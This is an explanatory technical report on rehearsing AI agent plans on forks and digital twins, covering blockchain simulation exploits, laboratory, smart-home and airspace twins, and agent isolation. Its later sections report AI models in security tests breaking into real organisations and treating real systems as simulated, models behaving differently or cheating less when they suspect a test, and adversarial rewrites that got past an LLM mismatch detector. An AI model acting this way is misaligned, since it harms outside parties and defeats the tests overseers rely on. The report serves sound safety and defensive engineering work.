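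These exchanges are pools that hold two currencies and set their price by a formula. In the simplest type, the product of the two balances must stay constant, apart from fees. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether, Ethereum's own currency, and 2,000,000 tokens worth a dollar each. The price is then $2,000 per ether, and the product of the balances is 2 billion. The agent owns 1% of the pool, worth $40,000, and must work out what a 30% fall in ether's price would do.

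On one copy, the agent finds the two balances that give a price of $1,400 and still multiply to 2 billion. They are about 1,195 ether and $1,673,320, the balances the pool would have if traders sold it 195 ether. The agent's share is now worth $33,466. If it had kept its 10 ether and $20,000 outside the pool, it would have $34,000. On another copy the price rises by 30%, and the share is worth $45,607, compared with $46,000 outside. In both cases the position does worse than holding the currencies, so it makes sense only if the agent expects to earn enough in trading fees to cover the difference.

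Moore also proves a limit on the error of such a copy:

|K′ − K| ≤ nB

Here K′ is the product of the two balances on the copy after *n* swaps, K is the same product on the real chain, and B is the highest balance of the first currency that the real pool may reach during those swaps. All balances are in the currencies' smallest units. The error arises because the real contract works in whole units and rounds the second balance down by less than one unit per swap. Each rounding lowers the product by less than the first balance, which is at most B.

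In the example, ether has 18 decimal places and the dollar token might have 6. In that case, ten swaps with at most 1,200 ether in the pool could change the product by about six parts in a trillion.

The proof assumes that the copy starts from the exact state, that the pool charges no fees, and that the same swaps happen on the copy and the chain, so the agent has to run anyone else's trades on the copy too. The product is also a weak measure of accuracy, because swaps without fees barely change it, whatever the price. If another trader sold 195 ether to the real pool, the price would be 30% lower, but the product would still match the copy's almost perfectly. The bound shows that the copy's arithmetic is correct, but not how well the copy predicts what the agent will receive.

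### Opponents who act in the gap

Some traders change the state on purpose. They can usually see a transaction while it waits for a block, and they may profit by trading ahead of it. Suppose the agent simulates selling 10 ether to the same pool and expects $19,802. An opponent sees the waiting sale and places one trade before it and one after it, a tactic called a sandwich. The table leaves out fees.

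| Step | Ether in the pool | Dollars in the pool | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trades | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | |
| The opponent sells 50 ether | 1,050 | 1,904,762 | The opponent receives $95,238 |
| The agent sells 10 ether | 1,060 | 1,886,792 | The agent receives $17,969 |
| The opponent buys 50 ether back | 1,010 | 1,980,198 | The opponent pays $93,406 |

The opponent has its 50 ether back and a profit of about $1,830, which is exactly what the agent lost. The dry run calculated the sale correctly for the state it used. Average drift figures can therefore understate the risk for a plan that someone else can profit from disrupting.

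The owner of a hostile contract could exploit the same gap more directly. When a user's wallet simulates a transaction, the contract is set to pay the user. The owner then changes a setting before the user signs, and the same transaction takes the user's money. The preview was accurate when the wallet showed it, so the user has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

*TxT* (Ivanov, Yan and Kompalli, 2023) is designed to detect when a simulated result has expired. It runs the user's transaction on a separate, up-to-date node, shows the outcome, and then monitors the real chain. If another account sends a transaction to the same contract, TxT marks the result as expired, and the user has to test again.

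TxT also doesn't guarantee a result if the code reads any of eight changeable values, including the time, the block number and the gas price. A contract that reads the time could behave well today and steal money tomorrow. A contract that reads the gas price could detect the test, because TxT offers an unusually low price to keep the rest of the network from running the test transaction. TxT could assess 96.5% of 1.3 billion past transactions under this rule, but that figure doesn't show how long the results stayed valid.

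The expiry rule is too strict for busy contracts. A payment between two uninvolved people invalidates the test of any other payment in the same token, although it rarely affects that payment's outcome. In Heimbach and Babel's later data, the gas estimate changed for only 6.2% of Ethereum transactions that called token contracts.

The rule, as Ivanov and colleagues define it, can also miss real changes because it counts only transactions addressed directly to the same contract. An attacker could call that contract through another one, or change a price that it reads from another contract. A more precise test would record every storage slot the dry run read and check whether any of their values had changed just before sending the transaction. An attacker could still change those values while the transaction waits to be included in a block.

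### Checking during execution

The most reliable way to close the gap is to put the check inside the transaction. The agent can make its sale conditional on receiving at least 99.5% of the simulated amount, or $19,703. When the opponent's first trade lowers the proceeds below that minimum, the sale fails and the agent keeps its ether, losing only the fee for the failed transaction. Nobody can change the state between the check and the trade because both happen in one indivisible step. The agent still needs the dry run to work out a sensible minimum.

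Bobadilla and colleagues tested rules that work this way. For each of 28 past attacks on Ethereum contracts, they wrote a rule that the contract checks while it runs. One rule requires a currency exchange to return at least 99.5% of the amount put in. Each rule stopped the attack it was written for. But the researchers already knew how each attack worked, and they failed to write a suitable rule for 25 others, so the result is weak evidence of how well such rules would stop new attacks.

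Such rules can also block honest users. The rules changed the outcome of 1,526 past transactions, or 1.4% of those replayed. Some of these were earlier attacks or misuse of the contract, but others were legitimate. One rule, which rejected any price more than 10% away from a reference value, blocked 33 ordinary price readings on days when the market was moving quickly.

The agent has the same problem when it chooses its minimum. If it sets the minimum at 99.5% of the expected amount, a normal price movement may stop the sale. At 90%, the sandwich attack in the example would succeed, because the agent lost only a little over 9%.

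### Proposals that wait for a vote

Some plans on Ethereum wait for days before they run. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that manages shared money and contracts by voting. A member submits a proposal with a written description and the exact contract calls that will run if it passes. Most voters read only the description, so a mismatch between it and the calls can go unnoticed.

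*Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal submitted to a DAO called Pepe Cash. According to its description, which closely resembled an earlier, legitimate proposal, it would move about 4 trillion tokens to a marketing wallet. The code instead sent about 12.6 trillion tokens to an address the proposer controlled. Cai and colleagues found that a mismatch between description and code played a central part in 26 of 33 documented attacks on DAO voting since 2016, with losses of about $201 million.

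Running the proposal's calls on a fork often fails, because the contracts accept them only after a successful vote. Cai and colleagues therefore simulate the whole process. They fork Ethereum one block after the proposal's submission, impersonate accounts that have voted in the DAO before, and vote in favour. They then move the clock past the voting deadline and any waiting period, execute the proposal and record what it changes. This needs only public data, so anyone can run the simulation while the real vote is still open.

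The method worked for 332 of 358 active DAOs and produced results for 9,098 of 10,190 past proposals, or 89.3%. The other simulations failed because the execution reverted, the fork lacked outside price data they needed, or the DAO had unusual voting rules. The 89.3% counts every simulation that ran to the end, whether or not its effects matched the real execution.

State drift can be a much bigger problem when simulating a DAO proposal than in Heimbach and Babel's four-minute tests. The fork's clock moves forward by several days, but nobody trades on it. This hardly matters if the proposal transfers a fixed number of tokens, but if it calculates the amount from a market price, the real transfer may be quite different from the simulated one. Many DAOs have a waiting period after the vote, which is a good time to simulate the proposal again.

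The simulated effects still have to be compared with the description, which Cai and colleagues do with a language model. On 144 proposals, GPT-4o caught 46.6% of the mismatches when asked for an overall judgment, and 83.0% when it had to find a passage in the description that justified each action. The full system also requires an explicit address, amount or named operation for risky actions such as transfers. On 3,864 proposals it caught 98.3% of mismatches, but about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. That many false alarms seems acceptable if people review the warnings, since a missed theft can be impossible to reverse.

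These proposals already existed, so their descriptions weren't written to fool this system. Cai and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, the same model that ran the detector in this test, rewrite the descriptions of malicious proposals to get past the detector. An attacker that knew only the general method succeeded in about 20% of attempts, and one that had the detector's exact instructions and list of risky actions succeeded in about 30%. In these cases the simulation still showed where the money would go, but the detector accepted the attacker's explanation.

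## Physical systems: when the copy is a model

A fork of Ethereum contains the same programs and balances as the real chain. An operator can't copy a laboratory robot, a lamp or an aircraft this way, so a dry run for physical equipment uses a digital twin, a computational model kept up to date with data from the real system. The operator can fork the twin like any other software, but its record of the current state may be wrong, and its rules for predicting what happens next may leave out something that matters.

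### A laboratory robot

VERID, a control system for automated laboratories, requires a dry run before any equipment moves. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), Delley, Coller and colleagues, who all worked at Google, tested VERID with food colouring and water on a robot that can move liquids with eight pipettes at once. The agent ran on a preview version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

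The twin lists every item on the robot's work surface, with its position, shape and contents. For each well (a small cup in a plate of 96), it records the liquid, its volume and its height. The agent writes its plan in blocks of commands. The controller clones the twin's current state and runs a block on the clone, skipping waiting times. If the block passes, the agent can send it to the robot. VERID repeats the check on the latest state just before the robot starts, so this form of plan replay leaves very little time for state drift.

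When a command moves liquid, the simulation subtracts the volume from one container and adds it to another. It doesn't calculate how the liquid flows.

| What the twin tracks | Errors it can catch | Effects it missed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The volume in each container | Drawing air from an empty well, or overfilling one | Dense dye sinks and collects at the bottom |
| The supply and state of pipette tips | Running out of tips | Dye clings to the inside of a used tip |
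| Positions, shapes and lids | Pipetting into a covered plate, or lowering tips into a container that is too short | Small height differences press some tips against the floor of a well |

In one test, the agent had to dilute four concentrated dyes to set strengths. Each dye was in a 15.7 mL trough, where the planned 12 mL left room for only about 30% more. The agent didn't know the dyes' starting strengths well enough to fit the dilution into that space, so it planned to top up each trough, measure the dye, remove some and then dilute the rest.

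The agent first proposed mixing a trough by lowering all eight tips into it together. The simulation rejected this because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. The agent then switched to mixing with seven tips, which span 63.0 mm, and taking samples with four tips at a time, and this plan passed.

A communication failure interrupted the real run on the fourth dye. The twin had recorded the completed steps, so the robot could continue from there. But samples from the eighth tip absorbed 28–47% less light than the others, which made that tip look faulty.

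The agent stopped and designed an experiment to find the cause. When all eight tips were dry, they delivered the same amount. When tips 1 to 7 mixed a trough first, tip 8 gave a reading about 28% lower than theirs. When tips 2 to 8 did the mixing, tip 1 gave the low reading instead. The dry tip had delivered the correct amount both times, and the other seven had delivered too much. Mixing had coated the insides of those seven tips with concentrated dye, which washed off into the next well and added 4.9 µL to a 12 µL sample, or about 41%.

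The coating also explained a mismatch between samples of different sizes. A 24 µL sample should contain twice as much dye as a 12 µL one. With 4.9 µL extra in each, the amounts were 28.9 and 16.9 µL, a ratio of only 1.71, or 14.5% too low.

The dry run had prevented a collision, but a plan that then passed it spoiled the measurements. The fault was easy to notice only because one tip had stayed dry. If the trough had been a millimetre longer, all eight tips could have gone in, picked up extra dye and produced matching readings. The mismatch between the 24 µL and 12 µL samples might then have been the only warning.

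Small physical effects can also build up over the steps of a plan. In another test, the robot had to halve the strength of each dye 11 times in a row, but each step reduced it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. At a factor of 1.5, the final strength would be 1/86 of the original instead of 1/2,048, or about 24 times too high. The volumes in the twin would probably have looked correct throughout.

The agent suspected poor mixing, and a person saw in video taken from the side that the tips had been working at the very bottom of the wells, where the dense dye collected. Some tips had pressed against the floor and become partly blocked. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and mixed the liquid vertically, the average factor was between 1.92 and 1.99.

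Agents can write down what they learn about such effects. In a third test, agents had to identify dye mixtures from camera images, while a separate instrument that they couldn't consult measured the right answers. One agent had an error score of 307 and left notes about the camera's limits and the imprecision of very small transfers. The next agent used the notes on a new set of mixtures and scored 58. In another pair, each agent had to commit to its whole experiment at once, and the error rose slightly, from 142 to 162. These appear to be single runs, so it is hard to tell how much the notes helped. The notes also guide the agent without adding rules to the simulation, so a plan that ignores them could still pass.

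Delley and colleagues don't report how many faulty plans the simulation caught or missed, so their tests show which kinds of error VERID can catch but not how often it catches them. VERID also has rules against dangerous combinations of chemicals, but the tests used food colouring and water, which could hardly put those rules to use.

### Lamps that pass in simulation

To estimate how often a simulated pass is wrong, someone has to run the same plans on real equipment and measure the results independently. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *SimVerity*, running matching commands in the smart-home simulator SimuHome and on real lamps, with a camera recording whether each lamp was on.

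They define the risk of false clearance as a conditional probability:

False clearance risk = Pr(the property fails on the real device | it passes in simulation)

A property is one specific thing to check, such as whether a lamp is dark 0.1 seconds after the command to turn it off. A false clearance here means that the real device failed a check that the simulated one had passed, whether or not the failure caused harm.

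Before each session, the researchers checked that the camera could tell a lit lamp from a dark one. Changing daylight sometimes made this impossible, and they discarded those sessions. They recorded no verdict for individual measurements that were missing or unreliable, because counting them as agreement would have made the simulator look better than it was.

The simulator passed every check in the table. The numbers are failures on the real lamps.

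| Property | Fixed plans, 240 trials | Live agent, 32 trials |
|---|---|---|
| The software already reports the new state when the command returns | 240 | 32 |
| The software reports the right state at the chosen time | 20 | 4 |
| The camera shows the right state at the chosen time | 42 | 12 |
| The lamp is in the right state after it has settled | 0 | 0 |

The results depend heavily on when the check runs. In a pilot test, the camera still showed the lamp on in all five trials that checked it 0.1 seconds after an "off" command. All 30 trials in that part of the pilot, including those five, passed once the lamp had settled.

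Every lamp eventually reached the commanded state, so the 42 failures matter only if something else depends on the lamp changing sooner. Saying that 17.5% of the fixed plans failed would therefore be misleading. A short delay could be serious in a plan that switches off a motor and immediately opens its safety guard. For such a plan, the gate should check the motor itself at the moment the guard would open, because a check a few seconds later would miss the problem.

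Waiting doesn't always help if the check relies on what the software reports. When someone turned on a television without using the smart-home system, the system still reported the old state about 160 seconds later. At two other sites, checks using the reported and settled states produced no false clearances in 200 trials. The software there changed a lamp's reported state only after the device confirmed the change. The cameras at those sites couldn't time changes of less than a second, so the trials can't be used to tell whether the brief delays seen in the first home also occurred there.

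Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict false clearances. They grouped the earlier trials by property, type of action and kind of setup, and estimated the risk in each group as (k + ½)/(n + 1), where k is the number of failures among n simulated passes. They fixed these estimates before testing them on a door sensor that controlled a lamp, a setup they hadn't yet measured physically. For this test, the passes came from the home's real control software connected to virtual devices.

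In all 11 sessions, the grouped estimates beat a method that ignored the property. But in the second series, which had eight sessions under controlled light, a simple table of each device's past delays beat the grouped estimates in seven. The average squared error of the forecasts was 0.034 for the table, 0.088 for the grouped estimates and 0.200 for the method that ignored the property. Six of those eight sessions produced identical results, so the series is much weaker evidence than eight independent tests. An operator with recent measurements of the actual devices should probably use those first.

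Live agents may also choose different actions on the real system, as in any re-run. In all 32 agent trials in the table, the agent made a plan and then carried it out, and its actions matched the intended scenario. Its 12 camera failures aren't comparable with the 42 for fixed plans, because the researchers timed the checks from the agent's last action and the camera recorded the lamp 0.4 to 0.7 seconds later than requested.

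Another agent chose each action after seeing the result of the last one. It matched the scenario in 23 of 32 trials (72%), took different actions in six and did nothing in three. Zhan and colleagues had set a minimum of 80% in advance, so they did not report a false clearance rate for this agent.

The same agent program matched every scenario in 128 simulated trials after the researchers connected it to a different language model. They had also changed the provider and the software that ran the model, so the improvement may not have come from the model itself.

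### Testing an airspace model claim by claim

Researchers can switch a lamp on and off hundreds of times, but they can't do the same with airliners full of passengers, so they have to rely mostly on recordings of past flights. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the upper airspace that London's area controllers manage. The Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter built the twin with NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider.

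This twin is used to train and test AI agents, not to approve instructions to real aircraft. An agent can take over one or more sectors of the simulated airspace, and the twin calculates how aircraft there respond to the agent's instructions. Aircraft that haven't yet entered those sectors follow their recorded paths, so they can't react to anything the agent does.

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out what the team would have to prove before calling the twin accurate enough for this purpose. They divide the overall claim into 11 smaller ones covering the data, the replay of past flights, the prediction of new flights and the connection to agents. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence and a written record of its assumptions. They don't yet claim that the twin has met the overall goal.

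The division helps locate errors. Suppose a controller tells a pilot to descend when ready, but the instruction is recorded as "descend now". The simulated aircraft will descend too early even if its flight model is perfect. The team can find such mistakes by checking the radar data for when the real aircraft began its descent.

One claim concerns 31 exercises from NATS's training college. Trainee controllers had completed each exercise 32 times in the college's simulator. The researchers started the twin from the same aircraft positions and issued the trainees' instructions at the same times. At each radar refresh, every six seconds, they measured how far each aircraft in the twin was from its position in the college's log.

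College instructors had suggested that errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would hardly affect the exercises. These limits are half the normal separation between aircraft, which is 1,000 feet or 5 nautical miles. The average errors were well below both limits in all 31 exercises. But the average can be low even when one aircraft is far from where it should be, so Keane and colleagues also propose checking the largest error on each flight.

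The recorded positions in this test came from another simulator. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent faces the same exercises as a human trainee, but it doesn't show that real aircraft would move the same way.

Pepper and colleagues compared the twin with radar data from one week in July 2019 for descending Boeing 737-800s. They also tested BADA, the standard industry model of aircraft performance.

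| Average error for descending Boeing 737-800s | Twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 16.8 knots | 23.0 knots |
| Rate of descent | 566 feet per minute | 1,009 feet per minute |

The twin was clearly better than BADA, but it may still not be accurate enough for every use. An error of 566 feet per minute puts the predicted height off by only 57 feet after six seconds, but if it persists for two minutes, the difference exceeds 1,100 feet, which is more than the required vertical separation. Keane and colleagues plan to test predictions over six seconds and also over the whole time between instructions, which will usually be harder.

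The week also falls within July to September 2019, the period the model's training data came from. Pepper and colleagues don't state whether they excluded these test flights from training, so the errors on new traffic could be larger.

Part of the error comes from differences between aircraft of the same type, such as weight and airline procedures. The twin can represent these differences by generating many possible descents instead of one. The researchers compared simulated and real times to the bottom of the descent for Boeing 737-800 flights kept out of the training. When both sets of times are sorted by length and paired in order, the average gap is 31.8 seconds. The team hasn't set a pass/fail limit for this measure.

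The twin has already been useful for testing agents. In January 2025, human assessors rated an agent that follows fixed rules unsatisfactory in all four skills they examined. By August it was satisfactory in three. The project also has a live feed of air traffic data, and in January 2026 it was aiming for a live shadow trial, in which agents would work alongside real traffic. It isn't clear whether that trial has begun.

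### Why more simulations may not help

An operator who doubts a simulated result might run it again many times. This reduces random error but leaves any bias in the model unchanged. If a model's predictions are wrong by b on average, and separate runs vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error after averaging n independent runs is:

b² + σ²/n

Suppose a twin predicts descents that are one minute too short on average, and its runs have a standard deviation of two minutes. The average of four runs has a typical error of about 1.4 minutes, and the average of 100 has a typical error of 1.02 minutes. No number of runs can bring the error below one minute. VERID's simulation has no randomness, so it would have approved the seven-tip plan every time.

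A second simulator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Zhan and colleagues tried one called S5-HES on 160 of the lamp trials, and its results matched SimuHome's in every case that both could evaluate. S5-HES works in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it couldn't evaluate the 40 trials that checked the lamp after 0.05 seconds. Requiring both simulators to approve a plan reduced the false clearance rate for the camera check from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because those 40 trials were left out.

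Repeating a physical experiment can fail for the same reason. Each time the robot mixed the trough in the same way, its seven wet tips delivered too much dye. The agent found the fault by changing which tip stayed dry and comparing the results.

A dry run can test the wrong plan even when the model has no physical errors. Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, used a language model to turn an operator's requests into settings for four simulated production lines that sort surgical instruments. The system caught seven of eight invalid inputs, but in another case it mistranslated a priority rule, and the wrong version reached the simulation. More accurate physics wouldn't have caught this error, because the simulation had no access to the operator's original request. Somebody has to compare the translated rule with that request before the dry run starts.

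## Agent tests in 2026 that reached real systems

A dry run on a fork of a computer system is riskier than one on a model of a laboratory, which can give a wrong answer but can't cause a real spill. The fork runs the same software as production and may contain the same passwords and addresses, so if its isolation fails, the dry run can cause the harm it was supposed to prevent.

In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests that should have had no internet access. The main account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026.

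### Three tests with an open connection

In each test, one of Anthropic's Claude models had to break into a machine at a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text, a common security exercise called capture the flag. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

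The earliest incidents date from April, and nobody noticed them until late July. After OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organisations. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't detected anything either.

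| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | 15 systems that ran a harmful software package it had published | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
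| An internal research model, one run | A company it found while looking for other targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Opus 4.7 did the most damage, obtaining passwords and access to several hundred rows of production data. In two of its runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then took the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was staged, and failed to recognise the genuine certificate authorities behind its secure connections. When real systems began to install the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the test.

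Only the newest model stopped by itself. Anthropic warns against reading much into this, because the three incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

According to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, OpenAI's models had got out by exploiting an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test, whereas the Claude models used a connection that someone had left open. Checking the network settings would have revealed the open connection but not the flaw.

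Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt to training, stricter security and organisational changes. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' tests and risks, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by the incidents.

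These were tests of what the models could do, not dry runs of business plans. The models had instructions to attack and ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its released models. A stock-ordering agent is much less likely to break into another company, but it could do harm without a break-in, because a fork of the retailer's systems contains the suppliers' real addresses and the passwords for placing orders.

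### What a fork must seal

Telling an agent that it is working on a copy doesn't isolate it. It can make a leak worse, since the Claude models treated real systems as legitimate targets after the prompt told them that nothing real was within reach. Anthropic thinks the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. An operator can therefore list the systems a plan may touch and tell the agent to treat everything else as real. The fork still needs barriers that work when the agent ignores or misunderstands this instruction.

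Network isolation is the most important barrier. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told SC Media that test networks should refuse outbound connections by default and log every attempt. The operator has to enforce this block outside the forked machine, because an agent with administrator rights could change a firewall inside it. The block also has to cover production, which may share a private network with the fork. Before the agent starts, the operator can try to reach production and an outside address from every forked machine, and cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. Each permitted service, such as a package server, needs its own review, since OpenAI's models escaped through one.

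The log can also reveal a missing stub, because every blocked connection is a call to an outside service that the plan would have made in production.

Live credentials are hard to remove from a fork. A database may store the key for a payment service in a settings table, and a fork of a whole machine also copies keys that programs hold in memory, where they remain even if the operator deletes them from a file. The operator has to replace the stored keys with test keys and restart the programs that loaded the old ones, which loses some of the state that the fork was meant to preserve. The operator can't cancel the copied key because production uses it too. In the long term, it is safer for production services to reject any request from the fork's network, even one with a valid key.

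Scheduled jobs on a fork can start before the agent acts. If the retailer forks a whole machine at 1:55 a.m., the copy will start its own nightly ordering job at 2:00. Moving the fork's clock forward to test next week's behaviour can start a week of jobs at once. The operator should create the fork with its network closed and its scheduler off, then start only the jobs the plan needs.

A fork also copies messages that production hasn't sent yet. If 500 delivery notices are waiting in a queue, production and the fork will both try to send them, and customers may receive each notice twice. Diverting the fork's messages to an outbox prevents this. The operator should mark the 500 copied messages so the reviewer doesn't mistake them for effects of the plan.

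### Personal data and the values that break plans

Even a well-sealed fork gives the agent a copy of customers' names, addresses and purchases. If the agent uses a language model hosted by another company, any row it reads may leave the operator's systems. Forks also make deletion harder, because a customer's record can remain in an old fork after the operator erases it from production.

Masking replaces personal details with invented ones, which can remove the fault that a dry run needs to find. Suppose an agent plans to require a different email address for every customer, but 40 couples in the real table each share an address. If masking gives every customer a random address, the new rule works on the fork and fails in production. A phone field that contains "call after six" could break a plan that reformats phone numbers, but a masked copy would probably contain a normal number.

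In a Thoughtworks podcast, Cam Casher says that testing on mock data means working against fiction, because the data may lack the shape and values of production data. He expects tests on real data to catch faults that tests on mock data miss. This is his judgement as a practitioner rather than a measured result, and he was discussing a database product with an employee of the company that sells it.

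Careful masking can keep some of the odd values. If the same real address is always replaced with the same invented one, the 40 shared addresses remain shared. The operator can also keep empty fields empty and badly formatted values badly formatted. But unusual values often identify a person. A birth date in 1915 may belong to only one customer, so keeping it weakens the masking, while changing it could hide a fault in a program that calculates ages.

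Copy-on-write also saves less storage when each fork is masked, because masking changes every customer's row. Masking one copy each night and making the day's forks from it uses less storage, but the forks will be up to a day out of date.

Plan replay partly avoids the trade-off. The agent can develop its plan on a masked fork, and a program without a language model can then run the finished steps on an unmasked one. The agent is told only whether each step worked and how many rows it changed. In the email example, it would learn that the rule had failed without seeing any customer's address. The program also has to filter database error messages, because they often include the value that caused the error.

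### How well models recognise a test

Isolation and masking both make a fork easier to tell from production, and an agent that notices might act differently there.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real conversations and coding sessions, then asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether someone had a genuine need for the answer. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real transcript, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The figure was 76% for the weakest models, and guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

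These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would detect unprompted. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may differ from a company's own traffic. Ratings also varied with the model that produced the transcripts, and all the models in one comparison rated Claude's real conversations as more natural than those of GPT or Gemini.

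*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses safety test results from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test transcripts, a reviewing model judged that internal signs of test recognition had influenced a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

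Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching US models within a few months.

### What recognition does to behaviour

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test.

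The gap may exist because the models misjudged the purpose of the test. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting them, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, they may have mistaken the warning for one of those instructions. The test only approximately matched the real sessions, so part of the gap may have other causes.

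A small experiment with a newer model found a large change in the other direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a difference as large as Fable 5.2's would matter a lot in a dry run.

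Other experiments found weaker effects. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, but most other results changed little, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of several open models. These edits had at most small effects on the models' answers.

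An operator can't apply a standard correction, such as assuming that an agent is a little more careful on a fork, because the effect of suspecting a test depends on the model and on the purpose it infers for the test. Most of this evidence also comes from safety tests with invented situations. A fork contains real data and an ordinary task, so an agent may have less reason to suspect a test.

Agents can also mistake production for a test, as Mythos 5 did with the internet. In the real coding sessions that Hsu and Arnesen studied, the models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases.

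### Replaying real usage with a new model

A more direct test of whether behaviour carries over is to predict it before a model's release and check afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers removed the last answer from conversations with an older model and had the new model write another. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, then counted them again in real use after the release.

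OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 1.5 of the real ones. When a rate changed by at least half, the method usually predicted the direction of the change. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same, partly because many of them did.

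The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This suggests that operators planning a dry run should first make sure the agent's tools and settings on the fork match production.

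The researchers also measured signs of test recognition in GPT-5.2.

| Material | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

A dry run with real data and a real request should be closer to the second row than to the last two. But the simulation covered only one answer per conversation, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps on a fork has many more chances to notice something odd. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that a model can recognize even a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

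For privacy reasons, the researchers left out business customers, temporary chats and people who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models, so the rates best describe the remaining users.

An operator could use the same method before switching an agent to a new model. The new model would repeat last month's tasks on forks, and the operator would compare its error rate with the old model's. The operator would write down the error rate expected after the switch, then count the real errors to check the forecast. The tests should also be about as long as the real tasks, as OpenAI recommends after incidents with an agent built for long tasks.

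### Why plan replay is safer than an agent re-run

Even an agent that can't tell the fork from production may act differently on each. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's five attempts at the same PGAIBench task didn't all end the same way. An agent's output is partly random, and small differences in what it reads, such as a new row or a later time, add to the variation.

Suppose an agent takes a harmful step in a fraction *f* of its runs on the fork and a fraction *p* of its runs on production. If the gate catches every harmful step and the runs are independent, the chance that an agent re-run passes the rehearsal and then does harm is:

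(1 − f) × p

If both fractions are 10%, the result is 9%. Of the agents that pass, 10% still do harm, the same rate as without rehearsal. The gate rejects agents whose rehearsal happened to go wrong, but passing it doesn't make an agent's next run any less likely to do harm.

Repeated rehearsals help the operator estimate the risk, but the operator has to pay for the agent's work in every run. After 20 clean runs, the operator can be 95% confident that *f* is below about 14%, and it takes about 300 clean runs to lower this limit to 1%. More rehearsals don't help if the agent acts differently on the fork. If *f* and *p* were Fable 5.2's cheating rates of 7% and 34%, about 32% of tasks would pass the rehearsal and then go wrong.

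Plan replay avoids most of this because the agent makes no new choices on production. Production runs the plan the agent made on the fork, even if the agent was unusually careful there because it suspected a test. If it was careless because it thought nothing was real, the gate can find the careless steps in the plan.

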